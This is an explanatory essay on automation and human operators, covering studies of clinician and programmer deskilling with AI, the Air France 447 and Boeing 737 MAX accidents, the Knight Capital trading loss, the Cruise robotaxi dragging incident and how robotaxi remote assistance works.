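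Nineteen doctors carried out 1,443 examinations without AI, some before AI was introduced and some after. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times as high as before (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

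All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of almost 28 years' experience. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in *Endoscopy*, is therefore wrong to say that the fall was greatest among less experienced doctors.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. In January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, and the clinics used the freed capacity to examine patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long doctors spent looking, and did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred.

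The patients in the second period were also slightly younger (median age 59, down from 62). The adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from those 60 or over, so it may have missed some of the effect. But more of the later patients were men, who are more likely to have adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate.

Another reason for caution is that detection was also lower in the examinations with AI. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% earlier without it, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The doctors may have become so much less attentive that even AI could not make up for it. A simpler explanation is that something about the patients or the workload had lowered detection whether or not the doctors used AI.

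The size of the fall also varied widely. At the clinic with the highest starting rate, detection fell by 12 percentage points from nearly 40%. Budzyń and colleagues accept that part of this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The rate fell by 15 points among the five female doctors and by 3 among the 14 male doctors, and nobody has explained the difference.

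Even if AI caused the whole fall, the doctors had probably not forgotten how to find adenomas. They were still doing almost half of their examinations without AI, and only a few months had passed. Losing a skill through lack of use should take longer. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that people who get used to a decision aid become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected help from a computer. A change of habit could appear within weeks, but might also be easier to reverse than forgetting.

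### Later colonoscopy studies

In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had weakened the doctors' skills, and later studies support his caution.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. A polyp is any growth on the bowel wall, whether or not it is an adenoma. The odds ratios below compare examinations without AI after a period of exposure with those before it, and a ratio under 1 means detection fell.

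| Doctors | Before AI | Without AI, after exposure | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly. The less experienced doctors appear to have improved, but this is mostly because three of them with fairly high detection rates did 338 of the 476 examinations in the last phase. The odds ratio, which accounts for which doctor did each examination, is close to 1.

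The experienced doctors are the better comparison with Poland. Their interval corresponds to a detection rate of about 23% to 31% after exposure, against 28.3% before. A fall as steep as the Polish one therefore looks less likely, but the trial cannot rule out a smaller fall. The trial also had no group of doctors who never used AI, and it counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, so it could have missed a decline in finding very small ones.

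In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed doctors for three years at a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 patients, matched so that those examined with and without AI were similar. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% maintained a higher rate when they worked without AI. The others showed no significant change.

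This study lasted three years, much longer than the Polish one, but it covered a single hospital, and the editorial notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. The doctors also moved between rooms with and without AI throughout, which may have kept them in practice. Critics noticed that the doctors found more invasive cancers in the examinations without AI. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), by Okumura's team, attributes this to small numbers and unmeasured differences between patients, and agrees that studies of deskilling vary too much for definite conclusions.

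Two reviews from autumn 2026 treat the question as open. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill after using AI, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the studies of colonoscopy inconsistent. Researchers have not yet reproduced the fall in the Polish study, so it is best treated as a warning. Clinicians who still work regularly without AI may lose little or no skill on average over months or a few years. None of these studies shows what happens to doctors who use AI in every examination for ten years.

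### Skills that newcomers never acquire

Experienced doctors and pilots learned their work before they had much help from machines. A newcomer who starts with the machine may never go through the mistakes and repetition that built their skills. Comparing performance before and after automation will not detect this gap, because the newcomer has not lost any skill. Researchers need to compare people who learned with the machine to people who learned without it.

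Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran an experiment with 52 programmers. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a software library, new to all of them, that helps a program do several things at once. One task was to write a timer that kept counting while other functions ran. Half could ask an AI assistant for explanations or complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without AI, with questions on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

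The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, a large difference (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). The paper reports this as 17%, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. AI did not make participants significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. However, everyone with AI completed the second task, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time.

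The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Participants without AI had met more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. The group with AI completed more work but understood it less, so an employer who looked only at the finished programs would have missed the difference in understanding.

Participants' speed and quiz scores seemed to depend on how they used the assistant. The four who handed it all the coding finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. Another four repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code, and they took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven asked only about concepts and corrected their own errors, and they took 22 minutes and scored 65%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn.

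The experiment measured learning within about an hour, so it cannot show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using Trio. The assistant was a GPT-4o chatbot that people had to prompt for help. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with newer coding agents, which do more of the work without being asked.

A colonoscopy study partly contradicts the evidence that automation erodes skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 colonoscopies each after training, all done without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%.

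The study covered 6,000 patients but only six doctors, so the difference is less precise than the number of patients makes it look. The doctors weren't randomly assigned to their training, and one unusually careful doctor could account for much of a group's result. In the Norwegian trial, less experienced doctors' polyp detection rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they were using AI, but they showed no clear improvement once it was removed, which suggests they learned little from it.

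Differences between the tools may explain why the programmers learned less and the trainee doctors did not. A polyp detector draws a box, but the trainee still has to steer the camera, look at the spot and decide what it is. The boxes may also teach the trainee what to look for. The programming assistant could write the whole answer. If this explanation is right, newcomers learn least when the machine does the part of the task they need to learn. No experiment has compared the two designs directly.

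*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews similar experiments and finds that AI often improves immediate performance, while later performance without it stays the same or gets worse, depending on how people interact with it. The paper argues that nobody can tell whether AI is eroding learning across society, because experiments that measure learning are small, and companies that record AI use on a large scale record only what people do with its help.

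### When does lost skill make a system less safe?

Most drivers today have never adjusted a choke, the manual control that older cars needed for a cold start. The skill has almost disappeared without making anyone less safe, because the automatic version works and a driver whose engine won't start can call for help. Losing skill to automation matters only if people will have to work without the machine or need that skill to supervise it.

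For colonoscopy, the balance depends on how often doctors work without AI. Let b be the detection rate before AI, a the rate with AI, w the rate without it after doctors have become used to it, and u the share of examinations they do without it. The average rate is then (1 − u)a + uw. If a is higher than both b and w, and w is lower than b, the average is better than before as long as

u < (a − b) / (a − w)

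Suppose AI caused the entire fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate without AI, from 28.4% to 22.4%. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If that gain is added to the original rate, the detection rate with AI is 36.5%, and patients are better off on average as long as doctors do fewer than 57% of examinations without AI.

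But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors in such trials had already become worse at working without AI, which would exaggerate its benefit. If the 8.1 points are added to the lower rate, a is only 30.5%, and the limit falls to 26%. If a is instead the 25.3% that the Polish doctors achieved with AI, patients would be worse off whatever the value of u. The most important unknown is therefore how well doctors perform with AI compared with the same doctors before they had used it.

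A much larger study had a more favourable result. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* describes a comparison of more than 100,000 colonoscopies at facilities that installed AI devices with more than 220,000 at facilities that did not. The odds of finding an adenoma rose by 22% where the devices were available. If the doctors' own ability declined seriously, that reduced the gain but evidently did not cancel it.

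Detection rate is also only a stand-in for patients' health. Many of the extra adenomas that AI finds are tiny. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). *Bridging the Precancerous Gap* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. So neither the benefit of the AI nor any harm from lost skill has been shown to extend to patients' health.

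Average skill loss is a poor guide to risk where operators take over only when something has gone wrong. If a clinic's AI breaks down, the patient can usually come back another day, and AI outages elsewhere do not make an examination without AI riskier. An airline crew cannot postpone the rest of a flight, and the rare times when it must work without automation may be the most dangerous.

People need skill to supervise a machine even when it is working. A programmer who reviews AI-written code has to find the errors in it, and the AI group in Shen and Tamkin's experiment fell furthest behind on the quiz questions about errors. Checking a finished answer may be easier than producing one, so the quiz does not measure how well people would supervise a machine. Similarly, testing what doctors can detect without AI does not show how well they judge the boxes that the AI draws. Researchers could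 measure supervisory skill by planting errors in the machine's output and counting how many of them people catch.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns long-term skill loss. The studies of pilots and colonoscopy did not follow the same professionals from manual work through a decade of monitoring, alongside a comparison group that kept working by hand. Such a study would have to test control, diagnosis and planning separately, since they may decline at different rates. It would also have to begin before the automation arrived, because once a hospital's doctors have all worked with AI for years, the hospital can no longer measure how good they were without it.

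## Why does automation surprise its operators?

Even when nothing has broken, operators who have kept all their skills can fail to take over if they do not understand what the automation has done. Suppose a driver sets a car's cruise control to 110 km/h on a motorway, then comes up behind a lorry. The car slows to 80 to keep its distance and follows the lorry for half an hour. The lorry takes an exit and the driver steers after it. The car's radar loses the lorry on the curve of the slip road, and the car speeds up towards 110 as it approaches a bend.

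The same five steps recur in more serious cases:

1. The automation changes mode, here from following a vehicle to holding a set speed. In other cases it stays in one mode but acts on a false sensor reading.
2. It gives little sign of this. In the car, a small symbol disappears from the dashboard.
3. The driver's picture of the situation is now out of date, because the driver still expects the car to stay behind the lorry.
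4. The mismatch shows up in the car's behaviour, when it accelerates.
5. By then the driver has only a second or two before the bend.

A driver whose car accelerates unexpectedly can brake without knowing why, but pilots may have no response that is safe regardless of the cause. An aircraft flying too slowly needs its nose lowered, for example, while one flying too fast may need it raised, so a crew that misreads the problem can make it worse.

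### Losing track of the mode

Pilots had difficulty with the much more automated cockpits that airlines introduced in the 1980s, and after incidents and accidents, NASA and others began to study how crews used them. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who carried out some of this research, linked automation surprises to gaps in mode awareness, which is a pilot's knowledge of what mode the automation is in and what it will do in that mode. In 1995 they drew attention to indirect mode changes, in which the automation changes its configuration beyond what the pilot has selected. For instance, an autopilot switches from climbing to level flight when it reaches its selected altitude, without anyone pressing a button. Pilots expect that change, but other changes depend on conditions they may not be watching.

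In 1989 Earl Wiener, another researcher on cockpit automation, described the problem as pilots asking what the automation is doing now and what it will do next. Dekker and Woods (2024), in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, add questions about the past, such as why the automation did something and how it got into its present mode. A mode label shows only what the automation is doing now. In the PARC/CAST group's observations, the crews who avoided mode confusion had, in effect, worked out in advance what it would do next.

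### Wrong, strong and silent

In the most dangerous form of automation surprise, according to Dekker and Woods, the automation is wrong, strong and silent. It is wrong because its model of the world does not match the world, strong because people have given it the authority to act on that model, and silent because it shows its operators little of what it is doing. They add that such automation is often hard to direct, so operators who realise what is happening may struggle to stop it.

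The "wrong" part comes from literal-mindedness, which is automation's inability to tell when its model of the world is wrong. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about this in 1950. Dekker and Woods name bad sensor readings and hidden dependencies between pieces of software as two sources of such errors, with examples from radiotherapy, drug infusion and runaway trading programs. Woods (2025) extends the warning to AI agents in slides from December. He predicts that agents will misbehave as people delegate more authority to them, and that the consequences will grow as the agents become more capable.

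However, strong automation is often right. The protection that stopped the Hudson captain from pitching up too far overrode his command and probably helped save lives. Dekker and Woods study accidents after the fact, so their paper cannot show how often strong automation causes harm compared with how often it prevents it. The paper is useful because it explains why crews find it so hard to recover when the automation is wrong.

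### Air France 447

An Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, reconstructs the flight from recorders that salvage teams raised from the Atlantic seabed 23 months later. The flight had three pilots so that they could take turns to rest. The captain left the cockpit about eight minutes before the trouble began. The co-pilot flying the plane had 2,936 hours of experience, and the co-pilot monitoring had 6,547.

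The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet through tropical cloud when ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed. The speed measurements no longer agreed, so the computers disconnected the autopilot and then the autothrust. They also switched the flight controls from normal law to a reserve set of rules called alternate law, which left the crew without the computers' usual protection against a stall. A wing stalls when it meets the air at such a steep angle that it loses much of its lift.

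| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | An alarm sounds. The pilot flying takes control, and soon makes large movements from side to side and pulls the nose up. |
| 11 s | The monitoring pilot says that they have lost the speeds. |
| 31 s | The left-hand speed display is correct again. |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot flying applies full thrust and goes on pulling the nose up. |
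| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board. |

In the first minute the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed as it gained height. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. The nose came down somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing to about 38,000 feet, where it stalled. All the speed displays were probably correct again within about a minute of the first fault, although the stall later made them fail again.

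BEA calls the original fault a "simple" loss of three sources of airspeed information. The expected response was to keep the aircraft steady with suitable pitch and thrust, identify the fault and follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The crew never called for that procedure, and Wiener's questions help to explain why. The alarm made it obvious that the autopilot was off, but nothing in the cockpit showed why. The computers had detected inconsistent speeds, yet the central display listed only the consequences, such as the loss of autothrust and the change to alternate law. It also showed a maximum speed and no minimum, which could have led the crew to think the danger was flying too fast.

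An indirect mode change made this worse. The flight director, the pair of crossbars that shows a pilot which way to steer, disappeared when the airspeed readings became unreliable and came back by itself several times. Before the fault, it had been set to hold cruising altitude. Four seconds before the continuous stall warning, it reappeared in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The only sign of the new mode was a label at the top of the display, and neither pilot read it out. The BEA thinks the pilot flying probably followed the crossbars. If he did, his response fits what *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines as automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which can persist despite contradictory information.

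The stall warning also applied its rules literally. Its computers rejected readings of the angle at which the air met the wings whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. That rule is reasonable for an aircraft that is barely moving, but this one was so deeply stalled that its measured speed fell below 60 knots in flight, and the warning stopped. When the pilot pushed the nose down, as he should have, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose up, which silenced it. The captain returned to the cockpit just as these interruptions began, and he did not identify the stall either.

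The monitoring pilot was also poorly placed to help. It was night, the aircraft was in cloud, and on an Airbus one pilot cannot easily see how the other is moving the control stick. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. None of the pilots mentioned the stall warning or the shaking that accompanies a stall. Later, the pilot flying said he had the impression that they were going fast, reduced the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. BEA infers from his recorded words and control movements that he may have feared an overspeed.

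### The Boeing 737 MAX

The automation on the A330 disconnected when its readings stopped making sense, whereas a system on the 737 MAX called MCAS kept acting on a false reading.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains why Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It worked only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were retracted, and it relied on one sensor for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, but if the angle-of-attack reading stayed high, it moved the stabiliser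 again five seconds later.

The accidents involved three flights, one of which landed safely. On 28 October 2018, on a Lion Air flight from Denpasar to Jakarta, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran for the whole flight. The left airspeed and altitude readings differed from the right. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS kept pushing the nose down and the crew kept correcting it. When they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, the captain disconnected the electric trim with two cutout switches. He turned it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and disconnected it again. The crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand.

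The captain told an engineer about the disagreeing instruments and a warning light, but the NTSB's summary of his report does not include the automatic trimming or his use of the cutout switches. The next morning, the same aircraft took off as Lion Air flight 610 with a different crew and the same sensor error. When MCAS began to act, the crew countered it and extended the flaps for almost two minutes. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement until the last few, which they did not fully correct. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

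MCAS could not act while the flaps were extended, but a crew could use that clue only if they knew the system existed. According to FlightGlobal, the Indonesian inquiry found no information about MCAS in the flight crew manuals, no mention of it in training and no procedure for a false angle-of-attack reading. The crew were also dealing with multiple alerts and frequent calls from air traffic control, and did not complete their checklists.

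The second crash shows that knowing how to stop the automation may not be enough. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa, and its left sensor soon read 59 degrees higher than the right. The NTSB reports that MCAS pushed the nose down twice and that the captain countered it but did not return the aircraft to balance. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. That stopped MCAS but also removed the electric trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling hard on the controls to stay level. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* records that the engines were still at take-off thrust. Dekker and Woods explain that at such high speed the pilots could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air on the tail. About half a minute before impact, the recorder showed two short electric trim inputs, so the cutout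 was no longer active. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it should not. Its test pilots flew that failure in a simulator, and it classed the hazard as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". But the test reproduced only the stabiliser's movement. It left out the false sensor reading that might cause the movement, so the pilots did not face the stick shaker and disagreeing instruments that the reading would also set off. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, correct it immediately and, if it continued, follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. US government guidance allowed these assumptions. The NTSB found that none of the crews on the three flights responded as Boeing had assumed.

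The name of the runaway stabiliser procedure may also have made it harder to recall. Boeing expected pilots to recognise continuous nose-down trimming as a runaway, but MCAS acted in bursts of up to ten seconds and stopped whenever a pilot used the trim switches, so the problem looked manageable.

### Withdrawing and persisting

The two designs failed in opposite ways. The A330's automation disengaged all at once, leaving the crew an aircraft they could have flown with small, steady inputs. In pitch, alternate law would have held it nearly level for a time if nobody had touched the stick. The hard part for the crew was understanding the handover before overcontrolling the aircraft. The MAX's automation never handed over control, so the crew had to work out that something was acting against them and stop it.

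The crews in the three crashes got stuck at different stages of recovery. The Air France pilots noticed at once that the autopilot had disconnected, but did not work out why. The Lion Air 610 crew did not identify the cause of their problem either, but they kept the aircraft flying for several minutes by correcting each movement as it came. The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches but could not then complete the recovery. In Christoffersen and Woods's terms, the A330 lacked observability, and the MAX lacked both observability and directability.

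Either design choice can be dangerous. If the A330's autopilot had kept flying on false speeds, it could have put the aircraft into a dive or a stall, which is the kind of error MCAS made. Automation that withdraws at the first doubtful reading would give crews more sudden handovers in bad weather. Boeing's fix made the MAX's automation more likely to withdraw. The company announced that MCAS would turn on only if both sensors agreed, would act only once in response to a false reading, and would never move the stabiliser further than a pilot could counteract with the control column.

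### Startle and unexpected events

Startle is the body's immediate reaction to something sudden, such as a loud alarm. Surprise is the discovery that events do not match expectations, and it can build slowly. The autopilot alarm on Air France 447 probably caused both. BEA attributes the pilot's abrupt first movements to startle and emotional shock, made worse by his lack of practice at high altitude, and notes that a crew of the Brazilian airline TAM reacted similarly. It considers surprise three seconds after such an alarm natural for any crew.

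Startle explains the first pull on the stick better than the minutes that followed. The BEA calls the initial reaction fairly easy to understand, but it lists possible reasons why the pilot kept the nose up, from concentrating on keeping the wings level to wanting to climb out of the cloud. The evidence of startle is also indirect, because nobody recorded the pilots' heart rates or eye movements.

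Training also helps less when a failure comes as a surprise. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) found that airline pilots handled abnormal events well when the events came in the form they had trained for, but less well when the events were unexpected. A pilot who passes a test on a familiar failure may therefore know the correct response but not recognise when to use it. A simulator study like this one may understate the problem, because pilots in a simulator usually suspect that something is about to go wrong.

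The co-pilots of Air France 447, for example, had both practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months. In that exercise the instruments disagreed but no other messages appeared. On the real flight, messages appeared in rapid succession, and none of them identified the airspeed fault. The co-pilots had also trained for stalls, but at low altitude, when they expected the warning and had prepared their response. Pilots are taught to apply full thrust at low altitude, and the pilot did so at a height where it could not prevent the stall.

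### Which explanation fits?

Writers on both cases tend to blame one of four problems: an engineering fault, a poor interface, poor training or deskilling. One way to compare these explanations is to ask whether fixing each problem alone would have prevented the accident.

An engineering fault explains the MAX crashes best. If MCAS had compared two sensors, it would not have acted on any of the three flights. By Dekker and Woods's account, somebody at Boeing asked in 2015 whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and the company kept the design anyway. But the first crash had other causes too. Indonesia's inquiry listed nine contributing factors. According to Molloy's summary in *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), it concluded that Boeing was the catalyst but the disaster would not have happened without the other factors. *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots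 contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019) lists airline maintenance and pilot errors among them. The inquiry's own report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), has sections on the replacement of the sensor and the handling of faults on earlier flights.

The engineering explanation for the loss of Air France 447 is correct but incomplete. Probes that stayed clear of ice would have prevented the accident, and the airline had begun to fit a newer type two days earlier. But other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and continued without straying far from their flight path, so a fault lasting about a minute does not by itself explain the fatal stall.

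The interface is another likely cause. On Air France 447, the crew got no message about the airspeed fault, the crossbars returned in a new mode, and the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was in a deep stall. Each of these misled the crew or left them without information they needed. BEA found that almost every crew who heard the stall warning in earlier events had thought it irrelevant, so the problem was not unique to these pilots. On the 737 MAX, the sensor fault produced several messages as well as the trimming, and none of them identified the cause. Indonesian investigators quoted by Bellamy (2019) said that this combination affected the crew's understanding. According to Dekker and Woods, an alert that could have shown the two sensors disagreeing did not work on 80% of the fleet. A better interface might have saved Lion Air 610, but it might have helped the Ethiopian crew less,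 because they found the right switches and then lacked the strength to turn the trim wheel.

The training explanation has more support in the Air France case. The co-pilots had never practised hand flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude, where the margin between a normal angle of attack and a stall is small. The earlier crews' steadier flying suggests that better preparation could have been enough, even with the same displays. For the MAX, the Denpasar flight offers some support, since its crew had the same aircraft and fault and landed safely without having heard of MCAS. But one success in three flights is a poor rate for a failure that Boeing had expected pilots to handle readily, and airlines cannot easily train pilots on a system that the manuals leave out.

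Deskilling has the least direct evidence in either case. An internal review at Air France found that some long-haul pilots, and some who had trained directly for airline flying, handled aircraft poorly. It also found a notable loss of general aeronautical knowledge. Both findings are consistent with deskilling. But the pilot flying Air France 447 had probably never acquired the skill he needed, because crews got no practice at flying by hand at high altitude. The Lion Air crew's repeated corrections suggest that their basic control was adequate for most of the flight. To establish deskilling, investigators would need earlier measurements of these pilots' skills, which nobody took.

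Dekker and Woods object to treating such accidents as separate engineering faults, each with its own repair. They argue that the next false input will come from somewhere else, so companies should plan for wrong, strong and silent automation as a type of failure in its own right. The A330 accident partly supports their argument. Unlike the MAX, the aircraft had redundancy, with three sources of airspeed and computers that compared them. Ice disrupted all three sources within seconds of each other. The comparison worked and the automation disengaged as designed, which left the crew as the remaining safeguard, and they needed to know why it had disengaged.

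## What happens when no operator is on the spot?

The Lion Air crew who landed safely at Jakarta stopped MCAS by switching off the electric trim, then trimmed the aircraft by hand. They could do this because they were on board. In an office on the ground, they would have received the aircraft's false readings and had no trim wheel to turn.

An operator who leaves a vehicle, plant or trading desk can no longer sense directly what is happening there. A driver can feel a wheel go over something or smell smoke, but a remote worker cannot. The operator also can no longer step in physically, such as by pushing a stalled car to the kerb or pulling out a plug.

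When no operator is on the spot, the human work moves to other people. Remote staff respond to requests from the software, and maintainers install and fix it. Emergency services and bystanders deal with the machine when it is in their way, although the company does not pay them and does not train most of them.

### Knight Capital

In 2012, nobody at the American broker Knight Capital checked each order before it went to the stock exchanges. A program called SMARS split every customer's order into smaller ones, sent them out, and was supposed to stop when the customer had all the shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what went wrong.

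That July, Knight installed new code in SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme. It was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one, where the flag still started Power Peg. No written procedure required anyone to check the work, and nobody did.

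Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was full, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting elsewhere and did not retest the function. So when the market opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth server kept sending orders without limit. It treated every order as unfilled, although another part of Knight's system had already recorded the orders as complete.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. The firm bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

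Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account, but they could not quickly tell where the positions came from because the account collected trades from several sources. Their monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy, did not display the limits and could not stop orders.

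The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. At one point they undid the latest change, a reasonable thing to try first, by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders were still arriving with the flag set, so those servers began to run Power Peg as well.

Knight had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions appeared, but the limit was not connected to any system that could block orders. An automatic cut-off there would probably have acted long before anyone understood the problem. Nobody can check 1,500 trades a second, so the case supports letting staff stop a machine before they know what is wrong with it more than it supports putting traders back in charge of each order. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million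 to settle the charges, without admitting or denying most of the findings.

### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the events and its dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes.

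Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the first collision, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The taxi's sensors detected that the other car had hit someone, and the taxi slowed slightly just before it hit her too. But in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the taxi had several possible ways to avoid hitting her.

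The worst failure came after the taxi's front wheel ran over the woman and left her underneath. The software had lost track of her, and it planned its next move without taking into account that the taxi had just run over what was presumably a pedestrian. The taxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). One of its cameras had part of her legs in view, but the software did not detect that the taxi was dragging anyone.

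The software had represented the accident as a minor collision, after which pulling over makes sense because it clears the road. Stopping the manoeuvre would have taken someone who knew that a person was under the car. Koopman's longer analysis, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), explains why the remote staff could not do this in time. They worked in Arizona, perhaps 700 to 800 miles away, and nobody was supervising the taxi continuously. By the time they connected, the taxi was already partway through the manoeuvre, which Koopman notes might have continued for up to 100 feet.

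He identifies two precautions that would have avoided the dragging. The taxi could have waited for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian, or Cruise could have kept a safety driver in the vehicle while it was still developing the technology. The first costs much less but depends on the software detecting that the taxi has hit a pedestrian.

The woman survived with severe injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying in part that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. With no driver to question, investigators depended heavily on recordings that the company held. Dan Luu, who published a detailed summary of the Quinn Emanuel report, thinks the conduct it criticised is normal in the technology industry and probably more open than that of most large technology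 companies. If he is right, regulators cannot rely on such companies to volunteer what a driver would have told them.

### How remote assistance works

Robotaxi companies use remote staff to help when the driving software is unsure what to do. Early in 2026 the US senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about this work, and Aurora (2026), Waymo, Tesla and Zoox were among those that replied. At Waymo, the largest of the American services, a request goes through these steps:

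1. The car meets an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle in its lane, and sends a request.
2. Software assigns the request to a free agent who has passed the test for that type of problem.
3. The agent answers a question or suggests a path.
4. The driving software checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect, then uses or rejects it.
5. The agent returns to the pool and waits for a request from another car.

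The exchange takes seconds on average, and the car usually resolves the problem before the agent replies. Agents do not watch particular cars, so they learn of a problem only if the software or someone at the scene reports it.

Other companies set different limits. Aurora's staff can advise its driverless lorries but never steer them. As a last resort, Tesla lets remote staff take over a car that is stopped or moving very slowly and drive it at up to 10 mph. Zoox tracks how busy its staff are and, if necessary, reduces the number of robotaxis available to passengers.

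According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time as of 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provided more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, although not every vehicle is on the road at once. About half the agents are in the Philippines. A specialist team in the United States handles collisions and contact with the police.

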